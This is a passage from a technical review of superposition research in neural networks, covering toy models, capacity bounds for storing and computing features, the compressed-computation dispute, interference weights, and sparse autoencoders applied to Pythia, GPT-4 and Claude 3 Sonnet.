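The 45-degree rotation fails the first condition because its directions don't overlap. The second condition rules out McGrath's solution, in which two features share one dimension with weights of about 0.71 each. Their directions overlap completely, but if the features occur independently, no decoder can separate them.

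Now suppose that the same two features always occur together and with equal strength. The network's reading of the first feature is 0.71 × 0.71 × *x*₁ + 0.71 × 0.71 × *x*₂, or about half of each. Since *x*₁ = *x*₂, the two halves add up to exactly the right answer, and no ReLU is necessary. The same weights now satisfy both conditions. Whether features are in superposition thus depends on the data as well as the weights. (One could object that two properties which always occur together are really one feature. The definition takes the list of features as given, so it can't settle that.)

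Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover a feature to the required tolerance, and nonlinear if only a nonlinear decoder can. The antipodal pairs found in 2022 are an example of nonlinear superposition.

In linear superposition, interference between correlated features can help the network reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues had treated interference as noise to avoid or filter out. To see how often it helps with realistic data, Prieto and colleagues trained the 2022 network on text from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage, so the experimenters still knew every feature, but the features were now correlated as words are in real language. For example, "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". No two of the twelve month words had perpendicular directions, but a linear decoder still recovered them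 with an *R*² of 0.98.

Words associated with the Beatles showed both kinds of interference. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, related words such as the band members' surnames supplied much of the signal, and the network reconstructed "Beatles" better than in isolation for 81% of the passages that contained it. When those related words appeared without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. In one network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, using a lenient *R*² threshold of 0.5.

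Helpful interference was most common when the network had few dimensions or was trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. If each of *n* features has a direction of length one, the squared weights add up to *n*. If the data vary mostly within *m* dimensions, projecting onto those dimensions requires a total of only *m*, so the penalty is smaller. This projection places related words close together, as in real language models. The regular shapes found in 2022 keep directions apart, so they did not explain this clustering.

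Some orderly arrangements do not come from superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict where one American city lies relative to another, and its representations of the 1,000 cities formed a recognisable map. The network needed only two quantities, the coordinates, rather than 1,000 overlapping city features. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an *R*² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22%. Rings of features, such as the months in order, raise similar questions about what counts as a single feature.

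Under the new definition, superposition no longer requires more features than dimensions. Two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) qualify because they overlap and a decoder can recover both perfectly, even though there are two dimensions for the two features. Features that share a neuron by accident could also qualify. Shi and colleagues therefore also measure the number of recoverable features per dimension. Only a value above 1 shows that a layer holds more features than dimensions.

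This count depends on the decoder. For two rare features stored as an antipodal pair in one dimension, the count is 2 if the decoder may use a ReLU. If the decoder is linear and the tolerance is below 1/2, the count is 0, because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance.

### The number of features that fit depends on the decoder

The linear representation hypothesis had combined the claim that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions with the claim that a linear probe can read each feature from that vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the first claim linear representation and the second linear accessibility, and prove that the second is more demanding.

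Suppose a layer stores *n* features, of which at most *k* are present at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. A linear probe must read every feature to within *ε*, whichever *k* features are present. If no two directions overlap by more than *ε*/*k*, the interference from *k* features adds up to at most *k* × *ε*/*k* = *ε*. Random directions in *m* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*m*, so keeping every overlap below *ε*/*k* takes roughly (*k*²/*ε*²) log *n* dimensions.

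Garg and colleagues also show that no other arrangement needs far fewer dimensions. At a fixed tolerance, the layer needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) × log(*n*/*k*) dimensions. If it had fewer, some probe would respond to at least 2*k* other features by more than *ε*/*k* each. At least *k* of those responses would have the same sign, and if those *k* features occurred together, the total error would exceed *ε*.

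A nonlinear decoder can work with far fewer dimensions than a linear probe. One such decoder, from compressed sensing, selects the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the activation vector. With suitable feature directions, it recovers the features exactly from about *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions, where *k* is the number of features present and *n* is the total number of features. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling *k* doubles the width this decoder needs and quadruples the width a linear probe needs. The total number of features matters much less for both, since it appears only inside a logarithm.

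Garg and colleagues prove that, for features that are simply present or absent, adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear probe doesn't remove the *k*² requirement. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if an input without the feature gives a higher linear reading than an input with it, the ReLU cannot correct that. It can still greatly reduce the average error, as it did in the original 2022 toy model, by turning many small false signals into zeros. The *k*² result is directly relevant to real networks because a neuron in the next layer computes this kind of reading.

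The *k*² requirement guarantees correct readings even for the worst combination of features, but a network may work well without that guarantee. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers one fixed combination at a time, with directions chosen at random. The false signals then differ in sign and largely cancel. Their sum is typically about √(*k*/*m*), compared with *k*/√*m* if they all had the same sign. A width proportional to *k* log *n* is therefore enough to read that combination correctly with high probability.

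For a million features with 50 present at once, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 7,600 dimensions if there is no other noise. The construction by Garg and colleagues, which has to work for every combination, gives about 645,000. Both widths are sufficient, not the smallest possible. Linear probes on a layer with several thousand dimensions could therefore read a great many features on typical inputs but misread some on unusual combinations.

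Garg and colleagues also found that a feature can have two different directions, one that the network writes along and one that a probe reads along. If the network writes cats along (1, 0) and happiness along (0.8, 0.6), the two writing directions have a dot product of 0.8. A probe along (1, −1.33) still reads cats without error, because its dot product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happiness direction. Each feature's reading direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' writing directions. In extreme constructions, all the writing directions nearly coincide and every probe still works, but this can't happen when all the directions have a length close to one. In the 2022 toy model, a feature's reading and writing directions couldn't differ, because the network had to use the same weights for both.

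### Storing features and computing with them

The basic toy model only had to reproduce its input. A real layer also has to compute new features from old ones, using a limited number of neurons.

Elhage and colleagues had already tried a small case of this in 2022, when they trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its sparse inputs. The obvious method uses two neurons per input, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The network had too few neurons for that, so it shared them between features. Shi and colleagues describe one method that Elhage's team found in the network's weights. A neuron that responded to one feature also pushed up an unrelated output, and a second neuron pushed that output back below zero, where the final ReLU set it to zero. Elhage and colleagues suggested that trained networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has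 its own neuron.

How far could such sharing go? Hänni and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, answered with a design for a network that computes the AND of every pair of inputs, that is, whether both are present. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it becomes active only if at least two of its inputs are present. To find out whether inputs A and B are both present, average the activations of all the neurons connected to both:

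- With only A and B present, each of these neurons computes 2 − 1 = 1, so the average is 1.
- With only A present, each computes 1 − 1 = 0, so the average is 0.
- With A and some third input C present, the neurons that also happen to be connected to C give a false 1. If each neuron connects to few inputs, there are not many of these, and the average stays near 0.

The number of neurons this design needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, far more slowly than the number of pairs. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. Hänni and colleagues also interleave computing layers with layers that clean up accumulated errors, so that the calculation can continue through a deep network. These results describe the limit of very large networks. The logarithm is raised to the eighth power,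 which for a million inputs comes to about 25 billion, so the formula is not a usable estimate for a real model.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) asks how few neurons a network needs to compute a given number of outputs. Consider a network design that, given the right weights, can output any ordered list of *N* pairwise ANDs. The *N* outputs have *N*! possible orders, so the weights need about *N* log *N* bits to specify one. A layer with *m* inputs and *m* outputs has *m*² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision per weight, *m* must be at least about √(*N* log *N*). Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit.

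Storing *N* features takes about log *N* dimensions if only a few are present at once. A million features need about 20 dimensions to store and about 4,500 neurons to compute, up to constant factors. The common claim that a layer has room for exponentially many features is therefore true only of storage. Under these assumptions, the number of new features a layer can compute grows no faster than its number of weights.

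This limit applies to a design that can handle every list, and one particular function may need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues' network uses far fewer to compute all pairs, but it always computes the same fixed set of outputs, so its weights need not specify which ones. Real tasks presumably fall between these two cases.

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Hänni and colleagues showed that even a layer with suitably random weights lets a linear readout recover the AND of any two inputs, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A probe may therefore detect such a combination even though the network never uses it.

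### The compressed-computation dispute

To find out whether training produces shared computation, researchers needed a small network that clearly used it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) seemed to have one in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. To test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms, they trained a network with 50 neurons to compute *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that used one neuron per function could compute at most 50 functions correctly and would leave out the other 50. Their network had a lower loss than that, and it seemed to compute all 100 functions at least partly.

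Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation rather than superposition, because superposition should depend heavily on how sparse the inputs are, and they suspected that their network's solution did not. They did not settle whether it was superposition. A few months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used the same network to test a successor method, which was expected to find a separate mechanism for each of the 100 functions.

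Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to an oversight in the set-up. Before reaching the neurons, the 100 inputs passed through a fixed table of weights *E* that gave each one a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A bypass carried these directions straight to the output, where the network read them back with the same table. Random directions are only nearly perpendicular, so the bypass delivered *E*ᵀ*Ex* where the task called for *x*. The 50 neurons had to make up the difference as well as compute the ReLUs. Their real target was

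*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where *M* = *I* − *E*ᵀ*E*

and *I* is the table that leaves every input unchanged. The matrix *M* mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. Nobody had intended it to be part of the task.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied *M* directly. With *M* set to zero, the network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs. The naive solution has a loss of 0.083 per feature, because it ignores half of the functions and each ignored function has an average loss of 1/6. The network's advantage over this solution grew as they made the entries of *M* larger, until the entries reached a typical size of about 0.03. When they took a network trained with the mixing term and continued its training without that term, its loss went straight back to the naive level, so *M* did more than help training find a good solution. The neurons' weights also lined up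 mostly with the 50 strongest directions of *M*.

This is convincing evidence that the network reduced its loss by partly correcting the mixing, not by computing 100 ReLUs. The explanation is incomplete, because when the researchers built weights by hand from *M* alone, they reproduced the general pattern but not the full improvement.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass, which also removed the mixing term. With the usual squared error, their network still learned only 50 of the 100 functions. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

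The exponent matters because ignoring a function causes a few large errors, whereas sharing neurons causes many small ones. Twelve errors of 0.3 add up to 1.08 when squared, slightly worse than a single error of 1. Raised to the fourth power, they add up to only 0.10, so sharing is much better. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

The researchers then worked out how the network does this. Each input activates its own group of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the groups of 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights map each group to the matching output. To test this, the researchers placed one input's activations on another input's group of neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output was the second input's. They also rebuilt the network from the list of groups and three numbers: one weight inside the groups, one weight outside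 them, and an overall scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's, while the naive solution's was 28 times the original's. Groups that the researchers designed themselves worked equally well in the rebuilt network, provided that all the groups were the same size, every neuron belonged to the same number of groups, and the groups overlapped as little as possible.

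This is much stronger evidence than a low loss, which had already misled people once. The groups also resemble the random connections in the design by Hänni and colleagues, although the trained network has a single layer and computes ReLUs instead of ANDs. It computes the 100 functions imperfectly, returning only about 81% of the correct value to limit interference, and the researchers can't yet explain all of the variation in its weights. In concurrent work, Gibson (2026) found that networks trained to identify which of their inputs were active also learned binary codes of this kind.

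Heimersheim is an author of all three papers in the dispute, so someone who had made the original claim also helped correct it. The correction required experiments because the trained network looked exactly as people expected shared computation to look.

This result also makes it harder to draw conclusions about computation from results about storage. Squared error was enough to produce shared storage in 2022 but not shared computation in the later network. The absolute-value network did share neurons under squared error, possibly because its final ReLU could remove false signals. The later network had no final ReLU. Language models train on a different loss, so these results do not show how much computation in superposition they do.

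### Interference weights

If features share dimensions, the connections between them do too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) work out how this affects a network's weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note they call very preliminary.

Olah and colleagues reuse the 2022 toy model but treat it as a simple calculation that copies each feature to the output. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other feature. The actual weights are the entries of *W*ᵀ*W*. For five features arranged as a pentagon, each feature's weight to itself is 1, but the weights between different features are 0.31 or −0.81. These 20 connections are not needed for the task and exist only because five directions had to fit in a plane. Olah and colleagues call them interference weights.

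In a toy model, researchers can distinguish useful weights from interference weights by training a second network from a different random start. Olah and colleagues did this with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The group had seen the same pattern earlier when comparing two small language models, which suggests that real networks also have interference weights.

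For a single network, the note considers two definitions. One compares each weight with its ideal value, which is the value it would have in a network with room for every feature. The other tests whether removing the weight makes the loss worse. The two definitions can give different results, and both take a great deal of computation to apply, since ten million features have a hundred trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions of features.

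A weight's size is not a reliable guide to whether it is useful, which limits the simpler alternative of ignoring small weights. The pentagon's interference weight of −0.81 is nearly as large in magnitude as its useful weights. In a larger toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights covered much the same range. Olah and colleagues also tried shortcuts that account for how often a connection is active and how much it usually contributes. These looked more promising, particularly when the aim was to keep the connections that matter most for the loss rather than find every useful one.

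This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read a network's weights as a description of what it does in general. When researchers first described polysemantic neurons, the difficulty was that one weight could stand for 25 different connections between meanings. Finding the right features was supposed to solve this, but according to the note it solves only half of the problem, because even a perfect list of features comes with a huge number of connections that serve no purpose.

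One way to avoid interference weights is to explain a single input at a time. Only a few features are active on any one input, so most of these weights have no effect. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding them was their main reason for developing attribution graphs, which trace how the active features led to one output. But even many such explanations do not show what the network would do on unexamined inputs.

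Olah and colleagues think that alignment research can probably ignore interference weights and study only the useful ones, though they say they are not fully convinced. Interference weights affect a network's behaviour and may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Anyone who wants to rule out bad behaviour on unusual inputs would have to account for these weights.

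## Sparse dictionary learning: looking for features in real language models

Researchers know every feature in a toy model and can read its direction from the weights, but in a language model they know neither the features nor the directions and can only record activation vectors. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each of these vectors is a weighted sum of a few directions from one large set. A big sample of vectors should then reveal the set, because few sets could rebuild every vector from only a handful of directions. Researchers call the search for such a set sparse dictionary learning, which was already an established technique in neuroscience and image processing.

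With 4,096 unknown strengths and only 512 measured numbers, infinitely many combinations of strengths fit. Requiring most of the strengths to be zero rules out nearly all of these combinations, as it does for the compressed-sensing decoder. Here, however, the directions are also unknown.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer that receives an activation vector and learns to output the same vector. Each unit in the hidden layer is a latent. For an activation vector *h*, latent *i* has the strength

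*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · (*h* − *c*) + *b*ᵢ)

and the SAE outputs the reconstruction

*ĥ* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each latent reads along one direction, *e*ᵢ, and writes along another, *d*ᵢ. The directions *d*ᵢ form the dictionary. The SAE also learns the constant vector *c* and the constant biases *b*ᵢ. Apart from *c*, the second equation has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with estimated strengths and directions in place of the true ones.

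Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average of

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many latents are used at once. The experimenter chooses its weight λ. The writing directions all have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions long and the strengths small.

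For a small example, take two dimensions and three latents, with *c* and the biases at zero. Each latent reads and writes along the same direction:

*d*₁ = (0.8, 0.6), *d*₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), *d*₃ = (0, −1)

Let the activation vector be (1.6, 1.2). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −0.56 and −1.2. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving strengths of 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is 2*d*₁ = (1.6, 1.2), so the error is zero.

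Other descriptions of the same vector are just as accurate. For instance, 3*d*₁ + *d*₂ + 1.2*d*₃ also equals (1.6, 1.2). But with λ = 0.2, the penalty for that description is 0.2 × 5.2 = 1.04, compared with only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for the description with one latent. This difference pushes training toward the simpler description.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths, a problem known as shrinkage. If the first latent's bias drops to −0.1, its strength becomes 1.9 and the reconstruction becomes (1.52, 1.14). The squared error rises to 0.01, but the penalty falls to 0.38, so the total of 0.39 is lower than before. Training reduces this total, so it pushes the strength below its true value.

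Several later designs avoid shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths. A gated SAE determines separately which latents are active and how strong they are. JumpReLU sets strengths below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) compared these approaches and found that all of them reconstructed activations better than the original design at the same sparsity, and that TopK did best overall.

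Interference affects SAEs too. If the first two features in the example are both present at strength 1, the activation vector is (0, 1.2) and each reading is 0.72 instead of 1. Using reading directions that differ from the writing directions can reduce such errors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that latents with similar writing directions in their trained SAEs had reading directions that were further apart.

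More powerful dictionary learning methods exist, but Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic worried that these might find features in the activations that the network itself can't access. An SAE computes a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, much as the network's own neurons do.

An SAE returns a dictionary for any data, whether or not the data are really sparse sums of fixed directions. The dictionary alone is therefore not evidence for superposition, and the studies needed another way to check what they had found.

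### Testing the method on known features

The obvious first check was to use data with known features, which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge did in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated 512 random directions in 256 dimensions to serve as features and added up about five of them, on average, to make each data point. The SAE received only these sums. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

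The researchers measured recovery by averaging the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest dictionary direction. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. For λ between about 0.03 and 0.3, the SAE recovered the true directions almost completely, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than the true set.

This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought that an SAE might reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions. That did happen when λ was too low, so a low reconstruction error is not enough to show that an SAE has found the right features.

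The true feature directions in a language model are unknown, so the researchers looked for signs that had accompanied good recovery in the toy data. One sign was that when a dictionary had more latents than there were features, some latents went dead, meaning they stopped responding to any input. Another was that dictionaries of different sizes contained similar directions if they were large enough, because only one of the many possible sets of directions is correct.

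These signs looked quite different in a language model with 31 million parameters. No latents went dead even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained different directions. The report gave a very tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in a model with 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted publishing that number because many people read too much into it. He also strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough.

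The experiment showed that a simple SAE can find the feature directions if a network's activations are sparse sums of them, as the 2022 work assumed. It did not test whether real networks' activations have this structure, because the toy data were constructed to have it.

### Why researchers gave up on building networks without superposition

As an alternative to dictionary learning, researchers still hoped to train networks that never form polysemantic neurons, and Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time on this. They expected such networks to perform worse, but thought even a poor one would be very useful for research.

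"Towards Monosemanticity" describes training networks to keep most neurons inactive, in the extreme case allowing only one to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explain why using a network with a single neuron, which is either on or off. The input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and that feature determines the next word. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct word.

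- If the neuron responds only to A, the network is certain whenever A is present. In the other three quarters of cases it has to guess among three words, so the loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, so the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The neuron responds identically to A and B, so nothing can recover them separately from it, which means the features are not in superposition. Mixing them directly lowers the loss, whereas Lecomte and colleagues had traced incidental polysemanticity to accidents of training.

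Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to a network's design could not produce a fully monosemantic language model, which settled a question about research strategy that had been open since 2020. They turned instead to decomposing networks after training. They argue that sparse autoencoders largely avoid the same problem because they minimise squared error instead of cross-entropy.

### The first dictionaries from language models

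A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep an activation vector called the residual stream for each token. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The ordinary neurons are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They assumed from the toy model that activations are sparse sums of directions, and tested whether the directions they found were easier to describe than those from other methods.

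GPT-4 wrote a short description of each latent based on text where the latent was active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would activate on other text. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, latents scored much better than individual dimensions, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

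The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and a latent that GPT-4 described as responding to legal terms and court cases scored only 0.19. Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so the advantage over other methods seems to come from sparsity. That advantage is not by itself evidence that the model represents more features than it has dimensions.

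Cunningham and colleagues also tested how latents affect the behaviour of Pythia-410M. After a sentence that mentions Alice and Bob, the model should complete "Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". They ran the prompt again with a different name in place of Bob, then copied latent strengths from that run into the original one, a few latents at a time, until the predictions matched those from the changed prompt. This took fewer latents than principal components. Dictionaries trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The test covers only one simple task, but it is stronger evidence than the descriptions because the SAE was not trained on the model's predictions.

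The method worked less well on MLP layers. So many latents went dead that the remaining ones were sometimes fewer than the neurons.

Bricken and colleagues made progress on this kind of layer, but in a much simpler model. Their transformer had a single MLP layer with 512 neurons, so they could trace a latent's effect on the output almost directly. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors and periodically reset dead latents so they could learn something new. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096. The researchers again assumed that activations are sparse sums of directions, and tested whether each latent had a clear meaning that matched its effect on the model's predictions.

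#### One latent in detail

One of the latents responds to Arabic script, which is also used for Farsi and Urdu. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in this script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% when the latent's activation is above 5, and 25% when it is barely active. The latent is inactive on some Arabic tokens, including the prefix "al-", but another latent for Arabic script is active on those.

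When the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held latents at a high strength during text generation, the model produced text that matched their descriptions of those latents.

Looking at individual neurons would not have revealed this latent. The neuron whose activity matched it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. The researchers also trained a second transformer from different random weights and gave it its own dictionary, which contained a very similar latent (correlation 0.91). Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

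#### Human ratings

Bricken and colleagues had deliberately chosen latents that were easy to check. To assess ordinary ones, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each from 0 to 14, based on how confident he was in his explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the effect on the model's predictions. The examples covered the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if one sees only their strongest activations.

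The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A 0 meant Jermyn, the rater, could not guess what the neuron represented. The sample was fairly small, at 162 latents and neurons in total, and Jermyn was an author of the study. The researchers had also excluded the 460 of 4,096 latents that were dead or almost never active. Still, the gap is very large, and two automated comparisons also favoured the latents.

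A dictionary might also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. To check this, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on its activations. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and they could make little sense of the others. This control now looks less reassuring, because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that standard measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for random and trained transformers. The latents' effects on the model's predictions are stronger evidence, since the SAE had no information about those effects.

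#### Splitting and clustering

As the dictionaries grew, single latents gave way to groups of more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 had three. One of them mostly responded to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more. (Whether splitting uncovers finer features of the network or only reflects the size of the dictionary is disputed.)

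The related latents had similar directions, unlike the evenly spaced features of the basic toy model. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the 2022 theory, which had motivated their experiment, was "missing something crucial". They suggested that features cluster partly because they occur together, but mainly because they have similar effects on the output. The latents for letters and digits in base64, for instance, predict nearly the same next tokens.

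### Scaling up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer is a very weak language model, and it was unclear whether SAEs would work on the models people use. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both tested this.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Dead latents were a serious obstacle at this size. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some experiments. The team reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in the largest SAE, mainly by initializing each latent's reading and writing directions to match and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents.

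Researchers assumed that activations are sparse sums of directions and tested how reconstruction error changes with the size of the dictionary and the language model. The error fell predictably as the dictionaries grew, but the fitted curve matched the results much better when it included some error that would remain at any dictionary size. Part of the activations may therefore be noise, or may have a structure that sparse sums of directions cannot capture. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

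Gao and colleagues also checked for features they expected to find, since low reconstruction error is not the real goal. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or language, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. Larger dictionaries generally contained better matches. But many latents were hard to interpret, especially in GPT-4, where a large fraction of randomly chosen activations did not fit a single meaning.

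In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method still yields meaningful latents in a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their approach explicitly assumes the linear representation and superposition hypotheses. They trained three SAEs on the middle of the residual stream, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Dead latents were again a problem, making up 65% of the largest dictionary and leaving about 12 million in use.

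The best-known latent is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. The researchers steered the model by fixing this latent at ten times its highest natural value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This confirms that the direction affects the output as its description suggests. But the value was far outside the normal range, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the model uses the direction in ordinary text.

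Removing latents at their natural strength is more informative on that point. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete the sentence about how he feels. The two latents whose removal most reduced the likelihood of "sad" relative to "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

(Templeton and colleagues also found latents related to deception, power-seeking and other safety concerns.)

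The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. A concept had an even chance of having one if it appeared roughly once in *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of latents in use. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion latents in use to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model may still represent a rare concept through a combination of more general features, so a missing latent doesn't mean that the SAE has lost the information.

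### How much the dictionaries capture

All four studies of language models reported how well their SAEs reconstructed the activations, but they used different measures.

| Study | Activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | residual stream of Pythia-70M, layer 2 | perplexity rises from 25 to 40 |
| Bricken and colleagues | MLP layer of a one-layer transformer | 79% of the layer's benefit kept with 4,096 latents, 94.5% with 131,072 |
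| Gao and colleagues | residual stream of GPT-4 | loss equal to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |
| Templeton and colleagues | residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet | at least 65% of variance explained |

In the first three studies, the researchers replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on it. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, so a rise to 40 is a considerable loss.

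Bricken and colleagues measured how much the MLP layer reduces the model's loss, using the model with that layer deleted as the baseline. Their SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of that reduction.

The choice of baseline can greatly affect how good an SAE looks. The GPT-4 SAE scores 98.2% on a measure like that of Bricken and colleagues, which uses a residual stream set to zero as the baseline. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstructions. For the same SAE, this was only a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

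The figure for Claude differs from the others because it measures explained variance, not the effect on the model's predictions. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could affect those predictions a great deal or hardly at all.

Better reconstruction isn't always an improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation vector its own direction. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

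### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Training a large SAE takes a lot of compute, but using an existing one takes fairly little, so published SAEs have made the method much more accessible. Gao and colleagues released their code, a full set of SAEs for the small open model GPT-2, and a website for browsing latents, including those from GPT-4. The researcher Neel Nanda had already reproduced the main results of *Towards Monosemanticity* on another one-layer model and published two SAEs with a tutorial.

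By 2026, SAEs were one of several related tools. Shi and colleagues also describe transcoders, which use sparse latents to imitate the computation done by part of a network, whereas an SAE only reconstructs activations. Anthropic's attribution graphs also rely on latents of this kind.

Researchers now use dictionaries to monitor a running model for a concept, steer a model, remove specific knowledge from it, and compare it before and after further training. They have also applied the method to models that do not process language. Shi and colleagues conclude that the latents are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

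However, the usual evaluations don't reliably show whether the latents match anything in the network. In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

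## Whether the latents are the network's own features

People who say that a sparse autoencoder has found a feature can mean several different things, and a score that supports one of them may have no bearing on another. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

| Level | Claim | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder can estimate the feature from the activation vector better than a guess made without it | a probe that does better than chance |
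| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's strength to a stated accuracy | a linear probe with an *R*² above 0.9 |
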